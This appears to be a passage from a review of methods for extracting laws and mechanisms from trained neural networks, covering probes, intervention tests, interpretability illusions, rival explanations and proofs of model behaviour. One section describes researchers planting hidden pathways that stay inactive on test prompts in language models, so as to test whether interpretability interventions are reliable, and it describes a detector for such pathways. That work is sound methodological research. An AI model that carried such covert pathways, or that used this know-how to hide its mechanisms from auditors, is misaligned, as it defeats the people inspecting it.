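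The control labels must preserve any shortcut a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A similar control for an orbit would use forces calculated from a false law as the labels. The frozen-network probes on orbits had no such control.

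### Features that resist a physical reading

A control that is too easy can make an unimportant feature look meaningful. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on nineteen kinds of simulation, from ordinary fluids to plasmas. They chose a simple case from its training data, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the 2,816 activations at one point midway through the network into 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

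To find features related to the physics, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked them by how closely their total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values in time, 99% of the correlations were below 0.30. With the real values, about 10% of all features exceeded that threshold. They conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the important features.

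The shuffling may be part of the problem, because it removes any trend from the series. Enstrophy tends to fall over time in these flows, so any feature whose activity drifts steadily will correlate with it. When the researchers ranked the features by their correlation with enstrophy's rate of change instead, the best correlation was 0.50, barely above that ranking's threshold of 0.48.

Maps of the features were also hard to interpret. Early in two simulations, the same features were active in similar places, such as the channels between layers, but the resemblance disappeared as the flows developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say this could reflect the autoencoder, the choice of network layer or the ranking method rather than Walrus. They didn't change any features to see how the predictions responded, so the study doesn't show whether Walrus uses a physical law in some other form.

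### Agreement and substitution

If a formula is supposed to describe a network, tests outside the training range should compare its predictions with the network's, including where the network is wrong.

Even when predictions agree closely, the individual parts of a law may be wrong. In the equation Liang and colleagues studied, if the data cover only a narrow range of concentrations, an error in the rate of spreading can cancel an error in the reaction rate, so that two different pairs of functions give nearly the same predictions. They therefore put their formulas back into the equation and simulated it from new starting conditions, which makes such cancellation less likely but can't exclude it.

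A substitution test, such as the one McCoy and colleagues ran on language models, means little unless researchers also delete the part that the formula replaces and compare the results. If the network barely needs that part, almost any formula will pass. The test should also check whether the network keeps making the same mistakes, which McCoy and colleagues did not do.

### Readable but unused

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, used interventions to ask whether networks use conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system evolves. Their main example is a pendulum without friction. Its state is its angle θ and angular velocity ω, and its energy is

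E = ½ω² − g cos θ,

where g is the strength of gravity, with mass and length set to 1. A network trained to predict the next state contained a direction in its activations from which a linear probe read the energy perfectly (R² = 1.00). The test of whether the network used this direction had four steps:

1. Choose two states of the pendulum, a target s and a donor s′.
2. Run the network on the target, but replace the part of its activations along the energy direction with the donor's. If h(s) stands for the activations and u for a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activations are h(s) + u(u·h(s′) − u·h(s)).
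3. Let the network finish its computation and record how much its output changes.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and calculate τ, the correlation between the change in output and the difference in energy between donor and target.

The result was τ = −0.01. The researchers then kept the activations fixed and trained a small new output to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends only on its energy. For this output, the same swaps gave τ = 0.97. They found the same pattern elsewhere, including in Poseidon-B, an existing 158-million-parameter network for predicting fluids and similar systems.

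| System and conserved quantity | Probe R² | τ, predicted next state | τ, new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a centre, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Two bodies under gravity, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Fluid in Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

It makes sense that the pendulum network would not use energy, because the angle and velocity already determine the next state. Its predictions might conserve energy almost perfectly even if no step computes it, so "energy is conserved" could be true of the outputs without describing how the network computes them.

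However, the paper's title overstates the second result. The high values of τ come from a separately trained output, so they show only that an output trained to use the energy direction will use it, not that the original network would have used energy if its own training had rewarded that. The effect may also be smaller than 0.97 suggests, since a more conservative estimate for the pendulum was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28).

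The near-zero values of τ could also come from a network that uses energy at every step. Extra energy makes a pendulum move faster in whichever direction it is already swinging, so it raises ω for a pendulum swinging one way and lowers it for one swinging the other way. Over many pairs, these effects cancel. Liao and Cao state that the swaps changed the predictions no more than swaps along a random direction did. That would answer this objection, but the figure they give compares averages that would cancel in the same way.

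Two other results need care. Liao and Cao list waves as another system in which energy is readable but unused, with an R² of 0.99, but elsewhere they report an R² of only 0.13 for the network trained to predict the next state. They also give one value of τ as −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere give the same quantity as about −0.7.

The best evidence that readability isn't enough comes from twelve networks trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. Probes read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve. Outside the training distribution, the six networks that relied on the shortcut were right only 14% of the time, while the other six were always right. The difference between the two kinds of τ separated the groups; it was about −0.13 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Liao and Cao report a correlation of 0.97 between this difference and accuracy, but that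 mostly reflects the gap between the two groups.

### LAWFUL, step by step

In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues tested a whole law instead of a single quantity. Their network predicts a radar signal from marker positions, not f from v as in the Doppler relation f = 2v/λ, so they first had to connect the network to the law.

1. **Input bridge.** This converts marker positions into velocities towards or away from the radar. If r is a marker's distance from the radar, its velocity is approximately (r at the next moment − r at the previous moment)/2Δt, where Δt is the time between recorded positions.
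2. **Output bridge.** The network predicts how much radar power returns at each frequency, and the bridge reduces this to the average frequency, weighted by power. The law gives one frequency per marker, which a second bridge averages using weights based on the surface area of each part of the body.
3. **Counterfactual inputs.** The researchers scale the markers' velocities towards or away from the radar by a factor α. According to the law, the frequency should also change by the factor α.
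4. **Consistency score.** For each α, they fit a line through the origin to the altered frequencies plotted against the original ones. If the network's slope is m(α) and the law's is g(α), the score is M = 1 − Σ(m(α) − g(α))² / Σ(g(α) − ḡ)², where ḡ is the average of the law's slopes.
5. **Sufficiency and necessity.** They copy a group of components' activations from the altered run into the original run. If the output now follows the law, the group is sufficient to carry the response. For necessity, they instead copy the activations of every other component. If the output no longer follows the law, the response needs the group.

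A perfect score is 1, and the complete network scored 0.988. A network that didn't respond at all would have a slope of 1 for every α, which gives a score of about −2 over the range the researchers used. The scores below are calculated from the differences they report. In the last column, the copied activations come from altered versions of randomly chosen moments in the recordings.

| Components in the group | Sufficiency: copy the group | Necessity: copy the rest | Copy the group from random moments |
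|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −2.09 | −1.40 |
| 6 | 0.81 | −2.20 | −1.53 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.51 | −2.06 |

The group of nine components, half the network, recovers 91% of the original score. The other nine alone produce essentially none of the response. The results with random moments show that success depends on copying the matching activations, not just on disturbing the right components.

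The values of α ran from −1.16 to 1.16 because the radar can resolve speeds up to 2.6 metres per second and the highest body speed in the training data was 2.24. Negative values reverse the walker's motion towards or away from the radar. The network followed the law closely throughout this range. The group of nine followed it best between 0 and 1 and departed from it sooner for negative values. When the researchers extended α to ±2, both the network and the group departed from the law. The Doppler relation still holds for a faster walker, but it describes the network well only within a limited range.

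A second family of inputs contained only sideways motion, which should produce almost no Doppler shift, and the network's response was suitably small.

Chen and colleagues also tested how the network obtains velocity. A linear probe could barely read velocity from the activations entering the part of the network that compares moments in time (R² = 0.019). No single attention head there raised R² above 0.213, but together the heads raised it to 0.761. Changing only which moments the heads attended to recovered much more of the Doppler response than changing the information they copied. Of two of the most important heads, one focused on early moments and the other on late ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the network compares distances at different times, as one would when calculating velocity by hand.

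The score does not test the law's constant factor, which cancels because each slope compares the network's altered output with its own original output. A network whose frequencies were all 10% too high would get the same score. The test therefore shows that frequency is proportional to velocity, but not that the factor is 2/λ. It also covers only the average frequency, although different parts of a walking body produce different frequencies.

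### The right answer through the wrong pathway

An intervention can produce the expected output without using the network's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns the input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

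Only the third activation affects the output. The first records the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants the network to act as if it were 5. Copying the third activation from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second activations instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first activation and adds half of it to the second, which the network never normally uses. From the output alone, the researcher might conclude that the network uses this direction to represent the input.

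Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts Mary. It does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for directions that carry this information. They then replaced the values along those directions with values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model prefer John. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

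| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in one block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the activations passed between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

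Makelov and colleagues found that swapping one direction within the block helped even though swapping the whole block didn't. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the block's output. The direction between layers passed the same checks. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned. They recommend searching in the activations passed between layers and never relying on the final output alone.

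#### Replies

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and say that such directions are facts about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this for the three-activation example, where a change of coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the real one, but their argument depends on treating components such as blocks and attention heads as meaningful units.

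Wu and colleagues also show that the test can reject a good direction. Removing the disconnected part from the third activation's direction before making the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the misleading direction does better on the test. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales what remains to length 1. Both directions then give 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the good direction look even worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the right direction in this example. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where a block has 768 outputs instead of one.

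Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. They regard changing 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, but Makelov and colleagues reply that several components with a similar effect could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

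#### How common is the problem?

Many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their normal range, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate hidden pathways.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. By disabling the pathways, the researchers could identify which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

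The distance of the altered activations from normal ones was a poor indicator of whether a successful swap relied on a planted pathway. In a task about predicting "he" or "she", successful swaps that relied on one tended to stay closer to normal activations than other successful swaps. Searching for a direction that changes the output was especially risky. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps along such directions in this task worked mainly through those pathways.

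Liu and Chen also developed a detector that forces later neurons back into their normal range and measures how much of an intervention's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside that range. The figure was about 30% in one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had barred the search from the direction that normally carries the information. The true rates could be higher, because the detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is unusual.

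These results cast more doubt on methods that search for a direction by its effect on the output than on the main Othello and radar experiments. The Othello researchers trained their probes to read the board, not to change the network's moves. Chen and colleagues copied whole components, which avoids the particular problem found in GPT-2, although they chose the components by their effect on the score. Mixing activations from two runs can still create combinations that never occur normally, and they did not test for this.

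## Can several different laws fit the same network?

More than one law can pass tests of agreement, substitution and intervention. Some of these laws are different formulas for the same outputs, and others are different accounts of how the network produces those outputs.

### Ties between formulas

Infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of outputs. If f(x) matches a network at x = 1, 2 and 3, then so does

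f(x) + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. These rivals are longer than f, so a preference for short formulas removes most of them.

Limited precision also creates ties between short formulas. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, tested programs that guess a formula from data. One example was the force on a charge q in an electric field E, which is F = qE. From points in a limited region, one program returned

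1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³,

which was fairly accurate near those points. When q and E are both 1, the two formulas differ by 1.4%. When both are 10, they differ by 23%.

Researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like, and its outputs contain no measurement noise. But a short formula rarely matches a trained network exactly, so the choice is usually between formulas that are all slightly wrong. Morales and Sheppard (2025) note in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* that searches find many formulas that differ in form but are nearly equivalent over the range studied. Some of these differences are harmless, such as writing a sine as a phase-shifted cosine, but others lead to different predictions outside that range.

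The search may also miss a shorter and more accurate formula for the network. Morales and Sheppard cite a 2022 proof that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which means that no known method can quickly find the best formula in every case. In Voigt and colleagues' tests, PySR recovered slightly more than 45% of 144 known formulas.

### When is there only one law to find?

Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, proved a result about recovering laws of the form

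∂u/∂t = f(t, u),

where u is a quantity that varies in space and time, such as a temperature, and f is the unknown law. Their method represents f with a network built from fractions of polynomials and chosen functions such as sines, so that its weights spell out a formula. Suppose that such a network can express a law that fits. As the measurements become complete and free of noise, the method then recovers a law that fits, and among those it finds one with the smallest penalty on its coefficients. A suitable penalty favours formulas with few terms. The theorem guarantees the true law only under a further condition, identifiability, which roughly means that no other law in the class fits the same measurements.

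Even perfect data may not identify a single law. Suppose u starts at 1 and grows as u = eᵗ. The laws f = u, f = eᵗ and f = (u + eᵗ)/2 all give its rate of change exactly, so more measurements of this solution cannot distinguish them. If a second solution starts at 2 and grows as 2eᵗ, its rate of change is also 2eᵗ, and only f = u of the three laws fits both solutions.

Morina and colleagues also cite a finding that a system's equations can in general be discovered from data only if the system is chaotic. A system that keeps repeating the same motion leaves most states unvisited, so the data can't determine the law there. For example, a planet repeats the same ellipse, so its orbit fits Kepler's law as well as Newton's.

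### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival mechanisms by enumerating the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute it are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

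The two versions always give the same answer, but their intermediate values can differ. When both inputs are 1, both brackets equal 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every subset of neurons and connections and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 explanations in all.
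- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

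These counts exaggerate the conflict. The same algorithm in different neurons counts as a different explanation, and if two circuits can each compute the output alone, the network may contain both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so few inputs could expose an incorrect label. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. There is still a real conflict in one network, where two different algorithms both scored perfectly on an intervention test.

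Similar conflicts occur in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

### Can any algorithm be aligned with any network?

To test an algorithm by intervention, researchers need a map from parts of the activations to the algorithm's variables, and they usually require this map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that requirement. An invertible function φ turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with those from another input, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network.

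They proved that for any network and any algorithm, some φ passes this test perfectly if five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
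5. The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, every input has its own activations, so a sufficiently complicated φ can act as a lookup table. It can recognise the input, assign the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and after a swap return activations that lead to the required output. Passing the test is then little evidence about the network, because φ itself contains the algorithm.

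Experiments showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In a trained network, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. Nonlinear maps even scored above 80% on networks with random weights. In small language models with random weights, they scored 100% on sentences like the one about Mary and John, although these models could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes a network that can do the task.

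However, an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else in a single step never scored much above 50%, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. A map learned on one set of names also failed on sentences with new names, so success on new names is better evidence than a perfect score on familiar ones.

Requiring linear maps only partly solves the problem. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also do part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

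### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also give the same answers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the clock algorithm, which represents numbers as points on circles and adds their angles. Others seemed to use a method the researchers named the pizza algorithm, which averages the two numbers' points instead.

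On an ordinary clock face, measured as before with 30° for each hour, the midpoint between a and b lies on a line through the centre, and the line's direction depends only on the sum. All pairs that add up to 2 o'clock have midpoints on the line from 30° to 210°. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For one circle, the scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

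pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 30° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | none (at the centre) | 1 | 0 |

The pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so a network needs several circles to compensate for each other's failures. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The pizza's advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply.

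The two kinds of network gave the same answers, but their scores differed. In the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. Many solutions fitted neither description, because only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They examined the inputs to the ReLU step in groups of neurons that shared a frequency, including groups from two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks. In the supposed clock network, too, these inputs formed a disc of midpoints, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm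 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also describes both kinds of network as using versions of one method, which combines approximate remainders to find the answer.

This is good evidence that the networks share an intermediate step, and it undermines the claim that one multiplies where the other averages. But their measured scores still differ. Whether they have one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description has to be.

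### Breaking ties by experiment

Further experiments can separate rival mechanisms if the rivals predict different results. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many trials this takes. Let D be the average information per trial that distinguishes the true mechanism from the closest one that would make a claim false. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

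ln(1/α)/D

trials, where α is the accepted risk of confirming a false one.

In one example, a tiny network with loops and another without them had identical outputs at a chosen delay, so D was zero for any experiment that only set the input and read the output at that time. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Since ln 20 is about 3, each trial supplied about 0.18 nats of information. Recording all four units reached the same odds in about four trials.

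He and colleagues also certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models. One certified claim was that the smallest sufficient circuit had exactly two attention heads. Experiments can therefore settle narrow claims even when many complete explanations remain possible.

### Breaking ties by length

Description length offers a way to choose between laws that no available experiment separates. It adds the bits needed to state a law to the bits needed to correct its errors:

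total = L(law) + L(errors).

Suppose there are n outputs, recorded in steps of ε, and the errors follow a bell curve with typical size σ. If σ is much larger than ε, correcting them takes about

L(errors) = n(log₂(σ/ε) + 2.05)

bits. With 1,000 outputs, steps of 0.0001 and a typical error of 0.02, this is about 9,690 bits. Halving the error to 0.01 lowers the logarithm by exactly 1, which saves one bit per output, or 1,000 bits in total. The more accurate formula is therefore better if it is less than 1,000 bits longer. With 12 symbols to choose from and 32 bits for each constant, 1,000 bits would pay for about 28 extra constants.

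Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a similar criterion, which subtracts an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves this score.

Exceptions have to count towards the total length, or a very short formula with many exceptions would always score best. A formula that matches 990 of 1,000 outputs looks perfect if a researcher dismisses the other ten as noise. But stating which ten are wrong takes about 78 bits, and if each output has 10,000 possible values, correcting them takes another 133. A formula that gets all 1,000 right is therefore better if it is less than 211 bits longer.

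A formula's length also depends on the language it is written in. A sine takes one symbol if the language includes it and a long series if it doesn't. Similarly, the law of gravity is shorter when written with the distance r than with separate coordinates. In two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount matters little for huge datasets but can easily exceed the difference in length between two short formulas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define length relative to background theory, and they warn that counting entities, counting bits and finding the shortest program can rank explanations differently.

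Researchers also choose how many outputs to include, because they can always generate more from the network. Suppose a network has 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, or 3.2 million bits, and a short formula needs 8 bits of correction per output. Beyond about 400,000 outputs, listing the weights takes fewer bits than the formula and its corrections. A comparison by description length should therefore state which inputs it covers and how precisely the formula has to match.

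### Is the simplest mechanism the true one?

A short law that reproduces much longer data is unlikely to have done so by luck. At most 2¹⁰⁰ laws are exactly 100 bits long, while 1,000 bits of data can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, so if the data were random, the chance that any of those laws would reproduce them would be at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Such a match shows that the law has captured a pattern in the data, but it is evidence about the network's mechanism only if the data include its activations as well as outputs.

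Training may also favour simple mechanisms. It often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can remove parts that contribute little. In a pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found extra circles that could have corrected the network's weak spots but hardly affected its final answers. They suspect these circles helped early in training and that weight decay later made them unimportant. In Sutter and colleagues' language model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on.

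However, the size of a circuit can depend on the training method as much as on the task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured how widely the computation was spread across a layer of 256 neurons. If aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

This equals 256 if all the sizes are the same and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Ordinary training gave about 154, and giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised the number to 254. Both networks used the same trigonometric algorithm, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The overall size of their weights was also nearly the same, so a penalty on total weight would hardly favour the smaller circuit.

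Circuit size can vary even when the training method stays the same. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

A network also doesn't have to use the shortest algorithm. A program for addition modulo 113 only has to add the two numbers and take the remainder, but the network that learned this task used its five clocks instead.

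## What can be proved about an extracted law?

You can prove that the short program for addition modulo 113 is correct without looking at the network with five clocks, so the proof would not show how the network adds, or even that it adds correctly. People who call an extracted law "verified" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
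|---|---|---|
| The law meets a specification | This program adds any two binary numbers | A proof about the program |
| The law matches the network | On all numbers of up to 20 digits, the program and the network give the same output | A proof or complete check that uses the network's weights and states the inputs and the allowed error |
| The law is true of the world | Gravity weakens with the square of the distance | Observation and experiment |

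### A proof about a program

The binary adder in *Opening the AI black box* illustrates the first claim. At each step, the program takes one digit from each number, a and b, and the old carry c. It produces an output digit s and a new carry c′. For all eight combinations of a, b and c,

s + 2c′ = a + b + c.

Let A, B and S be the numbers formed by the last n binary digits of the two inputs and the output, and let c be the carry. The program is correct if A + B = S + 2ⁿc after every step. This holds at the start, when everything is zero. The next step reads digits a and b and produces an output digit s and a new carry c′, with s + 2c′ = a + b + c. This adds 2ⁿ(a + b) to the left side. On the right, it replaces 2ⁿc with 2ⁿs + 2ⁿ⁺¹c′, which equals 2ⁿ(a + b + c), so the right side grows by the same amount. The equation therefore holds for numbers of any length.

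This argument doesn't use the network's weights. The network's memory consists of decimal numbers that cluster around four points, and if the clusters began to overlap after 10,000 digits, the network would fail but the proof would still be valid. Proving that the network matches the program at every length would require a limit on how far the numbers can drift from those points. For example, if each step halves any existing error and adds at most 0.01, an error that starts below 0.02 stays below 0.02 however long the input is.

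A law can also match a network but fail to meet its specification. An exact automaton for the network that accepted "25.net" as an email address would accept that string too. Proving that a law matches a network or meets a specification also doesn't show that the law is true of the world. For example, the proof that a planet attracted by an inverse-square force moves in one of Kepler's ellipses would still be valid if real gravity followed another law. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof about software depends on assumptions, simplifications and a match between the formal model and the system people actually run.

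### Proving that a network picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved how often a small transformer matches a known law. The transformer has to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

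The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. A vocabulary of v numbers gives vᴷ lists of length K, here 64⁴ = 16,777,216. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but the researchers estimate that it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. With lists of five numbers, there would be more than a billion lists to check. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

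A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the network's single attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 20, 5, 22, 19, the number 22 gets about 90% of the attention, so it becomes the network's top answer.

Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them could alone. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, it covers the list 7, 22, 30, 15 by checking lists made of 30, 15 and 7 and lists made of 30, 15 and 22. The number of cases grows with v³ instead of v⁴. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an average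 accuracy of 95.3%.

The researchers also wrote 100 shorter proof strategies, for a total of 102. The table gives average results for five of the 102, with operation counts rounded.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic (work grows with v³) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic (work grows with v²) | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
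| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the network approximated | 2 million | 28.3% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they simplify the network and assume the worst case for whatever they leave out. The averaging trick reduces this loss. Suppose an answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. When y = 1, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When y = 2, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The lead is therefore never below 9. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 2 for the second. If the proof first moves the second part's average for each y into the first part, the first part becomes 10 for both values of y and the second lies between −1 and 1, which gives the correct bound of 9.

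More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees at the same proof length. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and their bounds tended to be higher for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption. The relationship was fairly loose, with an R² of 0.41 for the proof strategy where it was clearest.

All these guarantees concern outputs. Brute force gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of the mechanism, so a good guarantee is evidence about the mechanism only if its proof is short. Proof length therefore plays a role similar to that of description length when comparing formulas.

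#### Why small errors compound

The network's attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, each with one main component and some small leftovers that almost disappear in the full product. A proof that avoids multiplying the matrices out takes less computation, but it has to allow for all the leftovers adding up in the same direction. A thousand errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.03, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

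A pattern in the errors could rule out the worst case, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no such pattern and no short reason why the noise stays small. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical errors, which would not prove a worst-case bound.

### Rival explanations of the same network

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used guarantees of this kind to assess two competing explanations of how neural networks combine permutations. The networks receive two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and have to output the result of combining them. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that such networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that they sort permutations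 into families called cosets, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation. With four objects, each object can be represented by a corner of a tetrahedron, and every permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. Five objects work the same way with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles a pair of points. It moves one according to the first permutation and the other according to the second, then compares their positions along a fixed direction. When the outputs of the neurons for all 25 pairs are added up, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. An ideal network of this kind that gets one pair of permutations right must therefore get all 14,400 right.

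The verifier, a program that turns an explanation into a guarantee, uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads the closest wrong one in the idealised network. One run is enough, because the lead is the same for every pair.
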